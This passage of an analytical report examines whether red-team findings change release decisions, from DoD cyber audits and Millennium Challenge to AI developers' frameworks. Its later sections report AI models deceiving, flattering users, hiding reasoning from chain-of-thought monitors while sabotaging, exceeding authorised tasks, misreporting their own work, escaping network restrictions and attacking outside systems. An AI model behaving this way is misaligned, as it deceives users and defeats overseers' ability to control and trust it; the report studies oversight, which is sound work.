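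### Whether anyone made the repairs

The Pentagon's inspector general has twice examined how the military fixes weaknesses found by cyber red teams. In December 2012, auditors found that the red teams did not report their results effectively and that the organisations they had attacked did not effectively correct the weaknesses. Those organisations also did not enter the weaknesses in repair plans, even though an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff required them to. The organisations agreed with all the auditors' recommendations.

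More than seven years later, DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined weaknesses that red teams had found in command exercises, operational tests and assessments of individual agencies. The audit found that organisations still did not consistently repair the weaknesses or include them in a plan. They had failed to assess how weaknesses affected their missions, to prioritise resources for repairs, or to pass red team reports to the people who needed them. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure they acted.

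None of these explanations mentions people doubting the findings. Some programme officials in GAO's audit had disputed the tests, but the inspector general describes organisations that let findings lapse without disputing them. The written duty to respond predated both audits, so this is a fairly clear case of what Ren and colleagues call policy–practice decoupling.

The public summary has categories for weaknesses that organisations had mitigated, partly mitigated or not mitigated, but it omits the number in each, and DoD OIG labels the full report as classified. The replies to the audit give figures for only one command. US Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, sent evidence of mitigation efforts for 19 of 41 weaknesses. The summary does not rate the severity of the other 22.

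In one reply, the managers of the Amphibious Combat Vehicle, which carries marines from ship to shore, promised to produce a plan by the end of February 2020 to address the vehicle's unrepaired weaknesses. The Marine Corps approved full-rate production that December. The public record doesn't show whether engineers had fixed the weaknesses by then, or whether anyone raised the red team's findings when the Marine Corps considered the decision.

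The DoD inspector general made 14 recommendations and still lists four as open. Three concern the number of red teams, their training and their tools. In 2019 the department had ten accredited teams, which could not meet all the requests for their services. The fourth is that Southern Command should rank its unrepaired weaknesses, deal with the high-risk ones at once and put any others it can't fix immediately into a plan.

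The recommendation to make someone responsible for follow-up is no longer listed as open. DoD wrote its 2024 instruction partly to answer this audit, and the instruction assigns that responsibility to an office. But this does not ensure that units repair more weaknesses, and only a new count of repairs would show whether they do. In June 2026 the inspector general summarised 12 of its reports on cyber weaknesses since 2019, and none of those issued after the follow-up audit was a new audit of the red teams.

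### Later audits of military bases

The closest later evidence comes from military base assessments that Congress ordered in a 2016 law. The assessors examined the control systems behind critical sites, such as those that run electricity, water and security alarms. They were not accredited cyber red teams, but they too gave their hosts a list of weaknesses with recommended repairs.

The Navy assessed 14 installations between July 2020 and November 2023, completing 11 of the assessments by the end of 2022. According to DoD OIG, by late 2024 it had made "minimal progress" on the weaknesses the assessments found. A Navy official said the service had believed the law required it only to identify weaknesses, not fix them. A separate departmental manual did require fixes.

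Even willing officials often did not know who was responsible for a repair. One command was responsible for the cybersecurity of control systems in base facilities, while another granted each system its formal authority to operate. Other systems on the same bases belonged to neither command. When the Navy could establish who owned a system, the commands sometimes disagreed about who should pay. For some weaknesses, a senior public works officer and the engineering command's chief information officer knew of no planned repair and could not name the person responsible. In many cases, the people who had known about an assessment had moved to other posts and left no records.

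An authority to operate is a release decision for a system already in use, since an official can shut the system down by withdrawing it. The published part of the audit describes no system that lost its authority because of the assessments, but much of the text is redacted. The auditors could also count only what the Navy documented, so they may have missed fixes that staff made without keeping proof.

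The audit had some effect before it was finished. In March 2024, the Navy began adding the weaknesses to a list it already used to track repairs elsewhere. But the Secretary of the Navy sent no comments on the draft report, so all four recommendations still had no agreed response when the final report came out.

The inspector general next examined the Air Force in *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (DoW OIG, 2026). The office had changed its title after the department took "Department of War" as a secondary name. The full report is classified secret, but the news site MeriTalk reports that the auditors found progress, although staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk weaknesses unresolved. The Air Force agreed to check that its repairs had worked and to document its plans for the remaining weaknesses. The services thus seem to differ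 in how well they act on this kind of finding.

Findings are also becoming easier to produce. DoW OIG (2026) describes an AI model that identified more than 10,000 serious weaknesses during testing, and warns that attackers can now target a known weakness within hours. More findings will do little to help organisations that struggle to make repairs, and might make matters worse if the important weaknesses get lost in a longer list.

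### Programmes with different reporting lines

The audits cover organisations that received findings and could leave them unaddressed. The Defense Science Board's 2003 review describes programmes in other positions. The last column of this table uses the six-step scale, where 3 means a release went ahead in a narrower form and 6 means nothing changed.

| Programme | Position | Effect that the board describes | Step |
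|---|---|---|---|
| Navy's submarine security programme | Answers to a senior official outside the submarine programme, who can order corrections | Decades of support, but no particular decision | Not known |
| Missile defence teams that described enemy countermeasures | Little contact with the designers | Little effect on the programme | 6 |
| Countermeasures Hands-On Program | Small teams without classified information | Unclear, despite flight tests | Not known |
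| Air Force red team | Independent of the project offices, with its own money for tests | Limited first production, then a better product | 3 |

The submarine programme's reporting line is the obvious difference, but the Defense Science Board lists other advantages. The programme had stable funding, very capable staff and an undisputed purpose. It also had a second customer in the Navy's own submarine hunters, who could use whatever it learned about detecting submarines. Any of these could help to explain why it lasted. The programme also adapted its question as the time a missile submarine had to survive changed. During the Cold War, that was hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange, and later the Navy thought in terms of days or months.

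A programme's long life doesn't show that it affected decisions, because it could survive for thirty years by reassuring admirals. This programme's direct access to someone who could order a correction makes that less likely, but the board's account includes no example of such an order.

The Countermeasures Hands-On Program, a missile defence red team, deliberately used people without special knowledge of missile defence to find out what a relatively unsophisticated enemy could build. By 2003 it had completed more than a dozen projects. A device that has flown is hard to dismiss as speculation, but the system's designers had no obvious obligation to account for it if it lay outside the intelligence agencies' set of threats.

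In the board's view, the Rumsfeld commission of 1998 helped make missile defence officials more willing to accept red team analyses that went beyond what intelligence had already observed. The commission, a challenge team, had disputed the assumption that kept other teams' findings out of the programme. This is one board's judgment about one agency, but comparing the two designs only as rivals would leave out this effect.

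The Air Force team comes closest to a documented change in a release decision. It could design and run its own field tests, and it recommended improvements along with its criticisms. It counted a project as a success if it changed a plan or acquisition. The example in the board's report is a product whose initial production was limited and which was later improved in an upgrade. The board doesn't name the product or give a date, and the example seems to come from the team's own account. The board also doesn't say how many of the team's projects ended this way, so readers can't tell whether the example is typical or the team's best result.

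### Millennium Challenge 2002

When a red team plays the enemy, its findings depend on how freely it can fight. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined real troops with computer simulation to test new concepts for fast, decisive operations. It cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, which represented a Persian Gulf state.

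Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) describes an exercise in which Van Riper commanded the enemy force. He expected the American side to attack first, so he struck before it could, with a mass of missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later restricted Van Riper's use of air defences, and he gave up command partway through.

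The controllers had a decent reason to refloat the fleet, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing and nobody would send them home over a simulated defeat in the opening days. The limits on air defences are harder to justify, because they affected what the experiment was meant to test. If the enemy may not shoot at the aircraft, their safe arrival is no evidence that the plan works.

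Van Riper took his complaint to the Defense Science Board. The board's task force had understood that the organisers would allow some free play and record when and why they restricted it. But it wrote that the exercise was "more demonstration than experiment", with events arranged in a way that ruled out free play. Officers from Joint Forces Command had told the task force that even when a concept fails, the experiment testing it fails only if nobody learns from it. The command's leaders denied at the time that they had rigged the result, but in its final report, which became public years later, the command conceded that the restrictions had ended up scripting an American victory.

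The command kept its concepts after the exercise, which puts the case at step 6. In 2008 General James Mattis, who then led the command, told it to stop using one of them, effects-based operations. He drew on real wars, including Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, so the decision doesn't count as a late success for Van Riper. The exercise also shows how an organisation can lose a finding before anyone writes a report. Its controllers changed the conditions under which new weaknesses could appear, whereas the units in the audits ignored weaknesses that red teams had already recorded.

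### The test office's report before full production

The US Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has a legal role in decisions to produce weapons. Congress created the post in 1983 to get an independent view of whether new weapons work. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, outside the services that buy the weapons. The director also oversees cyber tests of major programmes, including tests by red teams, and so can take their findings to the people who approve production, though the office is not a red team.

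The law lets a major programme build a limited number of weapons for testing and early use. Before the department decides to build more, the director must send a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department has to wait for the report but can go ahead even if the findings are damning.

The F-35 fighter shows both the force and the limits of this rule. The department had planned to decide on full-rate production in 2019, but the final trials needed a simulator that was not ready. The decision slipped by more than four years, to March 2024, but by then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under the rules for limited production. The test office had reported that the fleet was still less reliable and less often available than the services expected, and the department approved full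 production anyway.

The delay came from missing evidence, not a bad result. An independent tester can delay a decision by insisting on a test, even if nobody has to act on the results. The tester's capacity therefore matters, because an office with too few people may have to accept a weaker test or a less detailed report.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that a review had identified redundant work that the law did not require, and he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. The legal requirement for a report stayed in place. To tell whether the reports have become weaker, someone, preferably with access to the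 classified versions, would need to compare test plans and findings from before and after the cut.

### Red teams for military AI

Testing military AI raises the problems of testing both weapons and commercial language models. A red team may need to attack the software, the sensors that feed it and the people who rely on its answers. The Pentagon has tried two approaches that have enough public information to describe.

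The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a crowdsourced pilot on language models in military medicine and announced the results in January 2025. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

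A clinician can recognise a dangerous summary that an engineer would accept, so this was a sensible way to widen coverage. The total of 800 is hard to interpret because it could reflect a poor model or participants who made many attempts. The announcement did not give the number of attempts, how many findings were duplicates or how many could have hurt a patient.

The pilot was also not tied to a release decision. The office described both jobs as prospective uses and planned to turn the results into sets of test questions for judging future suppliers. It could require suppliers to pass those tests before a purchase if it set a pass mark in advance.

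The other approach is SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started it in 2025 to build a model AI red team for battlefield systems such as autonomous ground vehicles and drones. Researchers had already shown in laboratories that a printed pattern can make an image recogniser miss an object, and that corrupted training data can plant a hidden fault. They knew much less about whether such attacks work on a moving vehicle, in bad light, against a crew that may notice something odd. SABER is meant to test this by combining physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI itself.

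SABER is a research programme to develop a testing method. If it succeeds, it will produce a trained team and a set of tools, but another part of the department will still have to decide which systems the team attacks and who must respond to its findings. The history of the Countermeasures Hands-On Program suggests that the department should make these decisions early.

No published result from either effort is known to have stopped, delayed or narrowed the fielding of a military AI system. Some such results may be secret, since the department would have good reason not to disclose a flaw in a weapon. Since 2012 a directive, updated in 2023, has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the department fields them. A red team's findings could influence these reviews, which the department does not publish.

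The closest public case is a security assessment of a command system, not a red-team test of an AI model. In September 2025 an Army technology official wrote in a memorandum that a prototype of the service's new battlefield network, which Anduril and other companies were building, should be treated as "very high risk". The official wrote that the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. After the memorandum leaked, the Army said that the problems had been dealt with, and the programme continued. If the Army's account is accurate, the case belongs at step 4, where the owner repairs the weakness and the release goes ahead.

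Pressure to field AI quickly has meanwhile grown. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that gave about three million military and civilian staff access to a commercial model from Google. In a strategy memorandum the following month, Hegseth asked for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Most of the tests GAO studied took no more than a few weeks, so a red team could attack a chatbot in that time. Getting the supplier to fix the problems it found, and then checking the fixes, would be much harder to do within 30 days.

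## AI test results and release decisions: the developers' own accounts

Commercial AI developers publish more about their release decisions than armed forces do. A major model usually comes with a system card, a document describing the developer's tests and safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also explained several launches that it delayed, restricted or reversed. In nearly all these cases, the developer ran most of the tests, set the threshold, made the decision and wrote the account of it. Outsiders can check the dates and what customers could use, but seldom the deliberations. They also have reason to be wary, because California's attorney general sued OpenAI in late 2026, alleging an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

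### From a tester's prompt to a repeatable test

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how the company uses outside experts. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, since they know the model and its early results, and the experts can then add others. For each problem, an expert typically records the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reason for the rating. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example, so a tester can report a harm that the company does not count as a failure. If no policy covers it, staff can write a new one or change what they want the model to do.

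The experts' prompts can then become an automated test. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, testers found gaps in how the system handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had a language model write many more prompts like theirs, then checked automatically whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the ones that broke its policies. Staff can rerun such a test on later versions more cheaply than they could reconvene a panel of experts.

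A repeatable test keeps the prompts but may not record why the tester worried about them. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI has acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, and that models can recognise the pattern of a test and adjust their answers. The company now also has AI agents search for new failures, but their results don't show how often those failures would happen in ordinary use.

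Some findings led directly to repairs. Testers of DALL-E 2 found a type of prompt that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. This response is step 4 on the scale. But Ahmad and colleagues chose their examples to show what red teaming can achieve, and they do not say how many findings led to no change. They also conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers discover.

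### Who sets the threshold and who signs

OpenAI sets its own risk thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route. It has Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

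Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company chose in advance as suggesting a High or Critical capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has that capability or ask for a closer study, which may include red teaming by experts. If the model has the capability, a second report describes how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends a course of action, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

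The group has good reason for weighing the score alongside the rest of the evidence. A model may do badly because the testers didn't get the best out of it, so the framework treats any single test as a lower bound on what the model can do. But relying on judgment also lets managers argue about a result after they have seen it, which the admiral's threshold in April was meant to prevent.

Even a model that crosses a threshold is usually released, with more safeguards, at step 3 or 4. A High rating requires adequate safeguards before launch, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development only at Critical, and only until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

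The framework sets no threshold for risks outside the three categories. The 2025 revision removed persuasion, for example, which OpenAI now handles through other policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that 12 companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that new laws increasingly use them to hold the companies to account.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

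Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a stronger commitment in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy than it does now, promising to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons.

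Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause because its safeguards were inadequate if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and on risk reports, which outside reviewers can dispute.

The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. One objection is that Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and does so when it has the most to lose from pausing. A threshold with this exception resembles one that officials can rewrite after a bad result, although Anthropic published the exception in advance.

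OpenAI has a narrower exception, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's.

Shared thresholds would remove the reason for such exceptions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models pass a given level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders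 can't verify OpenAI's published scores. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's judgment conflicted with test scores when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. Automated tests measured skills and safety. Experienced staff used the model to judge its behaviour, in what they call "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

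OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users rather than help them honestly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company considered withholding the update because of the testers' concerns alone, but launched it on 24 and 25 April.

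By that Sunday, something had clearly gone wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The release decision belongs at step 6 because the testers' doubts had no effect. The withdrawal was a step 1 change, but OpenAI made it because of how the model behaved in use, not because of the testers' warning.

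OpenAI said the update had rewarded the model partly for answers that users rated thumbs-up, and that users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It said this and other changes had weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with users relied on similar evidence, including thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win users' approval was likely to do well in such a trial, so the good result was weaker evidence about its behaviour than it seemed.

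The decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The testers felt something was wrong but named no specific fault, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every update, OpenAI could have learned no more from their doubts about this one than from a critic who always objects.

OpenAI nevertheless called the launch a mistake and changed its process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. The first change matters most for red team design because it gives experts some standing to hold up a release without a test score. But OpenAI didn't specify how many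 experts must object or how serious their objections must be, so its leaders could still overrule them, as they did in April.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Anthropic an explicit recommendation, whereas the testers of GPT-4o had only a feeling. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to customers or inside the company, because of how often it found the model deceiving when that would help it reach a goal.

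Anthropic responded in the system card that Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations of the early version of Claude Opus 4, and that it believed it had largely dealt with the causes before release. Where it could run similar tests on the final model, it found rates of strategic deception comparable to or lower than those of other recent models. It released the model in May 2025.

This is a step 4 case, and Anthropic made the repair before launch. The company also met a duty to respond by publishing the criticism and its answer together. It is uncertain how much the advice contributed, because Anthropic had seen the same problems and might have repaired them anyway. Most of the evidence that the repair worked came from Anthropic, so a second assessment by Apollo, on the version customers received, would have been a stronger reply.

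### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also test the model further before any release.

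The formal rating followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for it. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led studies, it found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and worked out how to exploit them. Two days after the rating, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders.

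OpenAI says it "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" for several weeks, which makes this a step 2 case. Outsiders can't measure the delay because the company had not announced a launch date, but they can see the restriction, which on its own would make this a step 3 case.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development once a model reached Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it continued some smaller-scale work on the model under stricter controls. When it confirmed the rating, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The dates are consistent both with OpenAI taking precautions before its rule strictly required them and with it putting off the formal rating until a halt was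 no longer necessary.

The safeguards also had gaps. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and OpenAI also screens conversations for misuse and monitors what the model does. The screening may slow or stop honest users' work when it wrongly flags that work as an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

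OpenAI released Astra with a known weakness. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI justified the release by saying that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade the monitors, and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall. Taken alone, this finding belongs at step 5, where an objection is answered on the record. However, the news site Forkast reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams publicly expressed deep concern about the decline.

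### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's next decision, announced on 28 September 2026, was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

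According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Jain said the new model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less prone to give up when a task became hard. Customers would have noticed that improvement, so OpenAI probably gave something up by delaying the release.

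This case comes closest of all to a test that stopped a release, and it belongs at step 1. The faults were in the model's behaviour, and after its experience with GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch. The release also had a planned month that can be compared with the outcome, though the public learned of the plan and its cancellation at the same time.

For customers, the shelving of GPT-6.1 was closer to a delay, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 on most tests of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people intend) but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work. OpenAI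 had also found that the model was easier to talk into giving high-risk help, and adjusted its refusals before release.

Leaving out obstacles and misreporting actions are different faults, but both concern how a model reports its work to the user. OpenAI has not published a number for the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 did clearly better or the company judged a similar fault more leniently the second time.

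### When outside results arrive

An outside institute can influence a release only if the developer gets its results in time. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testers who see an early version can find problems while there is time to fix them, but later training may make their results obsolete. Testers who wait for the finished product examine what people will use, but they may report after people have started using it.

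OpenAI dealt with this for GPT-4o by giving testers several versions. The company states in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access for several months before the model's first launch in 2024. But that testing could not reveal the fault OpenAI introduced a year later, in one of several updates to the released model.

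Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 arrived early enough for Anthropic to act on it, but it described a version that Anthropic never released. There was less time for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model, and released it 27 days later.

The UK government's AI Security Institute was one of the testers. In simulations that touched no real systems, it found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out attacks without authorisation, according to Mint. Mint published this in late September, more than three weeks after the launch. The finding could have influenced the release only if OpenAI knew of it before the launch, which is possible.

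The institute's result also ranks Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from one of OpenAI's own tests. In that test, based on a security incident in July, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. This may be because OpenAI had trained Astra to respect the kind of restrictions used in that test, while the institute's simulations may have presented other situations. Astra may also have recognised some tests as tests. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model reasoned at length. Together, the two results give good reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model so far.

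OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 included results from the institute and several private evaluators, and some of these results conflicted with the company's own. For example, OpenAI's tests of biological capability showed a slight decline at one level, while a firm called Sequitur Research found large improvements. Readers can see the disagreement but can't tell whether it affected the launch.

Early outside testing still depends largely on the developer. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI arranges such testing when the company considers it warranted and when it is available and feasible. In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company, which could make some results available earlier.

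### Decisions driven by tests and by incidents

Incidents are another possible explanation for much of the caution in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test itself caused the damage, and OpenAI was alarmed by the break-in, not by the agents' score. According to Fortune (2026), the company took a week to learn of the break-in.

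OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited both the incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Fortune attributes the pause to the incident alone.

The order of events helps to separate the two. Immediately after the incident, and before it reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, so that conclusion can't have caused the stops. After reaching it, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools, a change it ties directly to the test results. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. OpenAI later described it as a pause "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident"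 and said it was meant to harden the systems used for training, so the incident was probably the main cause.

The table makes the same comparison for the other decisions. For pauses in training, step 2 means that development stopped for a time, even though no date had been published for a customer release.

| Decision | Contribution of tests | Contribution of incidents | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn, April 2025 | Experts' doubts, overruled before launch | Behaviour towards users, the direct cause | 1 |
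| Claude Opus 4 repaired, 2025 | Apollo's and Anthropic's findings | None reported | 4 |
| Two-week training pause, summer 2026 | Early results on Astra | The Hugging Face break-in, probably the main cause | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra delayed and restricted, September 2026 | The Critical rating, the main cause of the restriction | Lessons for the safeguards | 2 |
| Training stopped after 20 September 2026 | None reported | A model in training got past its network restrictions | 2 |
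| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Overstepping and inaccurate reports, the stated cause | Possibly a stricter standard | 1 |

In the simplest case, the September stop, a research model that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI ended the training run only about two and a half hours later. In August the company had said that staff should respond to its most serious alerts by pausing the activity, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was such an alert, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

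OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days after disclosing that incident, which involved a different model, and the day before technology executives were due at the White House. The incidents could have affected the decision without changing any test result. In the patrol ship case, the admiral waits if she thinks a serious flaw is more than 20 per cent likely. If an accident elsewhere convinces her that a flaw would do twice as much harm as she had assumed, her cut-off falls to 10 per cent. If testing leaves her estimate at 15 per cent, she would let the ships sail before the accident but not after it. Similarly, a year earlier OpenAI might have released a model with GPT-6.1's results.

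A developer can also slow down without a failed test or an accident. In 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said it made the decision independently of any security incidents. It told reporters that the delay was meant to strengthen safety. It gave no test result or threshold, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would have led it to proceed without a delay.

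The incidents also led OpenAI to make safety decisions earlier. Both happened during testing or training, so a review just before public release would have come too late. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any advanced training run of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it moves to customers. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the systems that contain them, so that red teams can find weaknesses in those systems before a model in training does.

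## Reviewers who dispute an AI developer's risk assessment

Someone at the company has to argue that a model's risk is acceptable, based on many test results, some assumptions about how harm could occur and a judgment of the safeguards. A test result alone can't settle the question. A group that disputes this argument is the closest AI counterpart to a military challenge team. It can accept every score in a system card and still object that the scores don't support the conclusion.

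Reviewers need a written argument to dispute. Some developers now provide one in a risk report, which gives the evidence that the risk from a model is at a stated level. A safety case is the same kind of document, written to show that a system is safe enough. Anthropic has published several risk reports since 2025 and has invited employees and outsiders to criticise them, so most of the public evidence on this kind of review comes from one company.

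### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team

Anthropic's internal critics are the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The team's leader calls it a "second line of defense" in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The first line is the staff who test the models and build the safeguards, and the stress-testing team reviews their work for flaws.

The Stress-Testing Team's mandate came from an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff wrote a report on what a model could do and, if it needed safeguards, a second report on those. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision, but Anthropic first had to ask internal teams for feedback. The Stress-Testing Team ran this review, so its criticism reached the decision-makers while they could still act on it.

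Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps much the same sequence. Experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They then send their decision to the board, along with the report and the feedback. These procedures don't name the Stress-Testing Team as the internal reviewer, so Anthropic could assign the review to someone else.

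Samuel Bowman, who led the work on Anthropic's first risk report, says the review team had all the information his own group had. According to his *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the team checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique.

Independence is harder to achieve because the team works for the company whose decisions it criticises. Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit was in a similar position inside military intelligence. Employees who are good at finding flaws in a report may still share its underlying assumptions, for example that the company's methods of detecting bad behaviour will keep up with its models.

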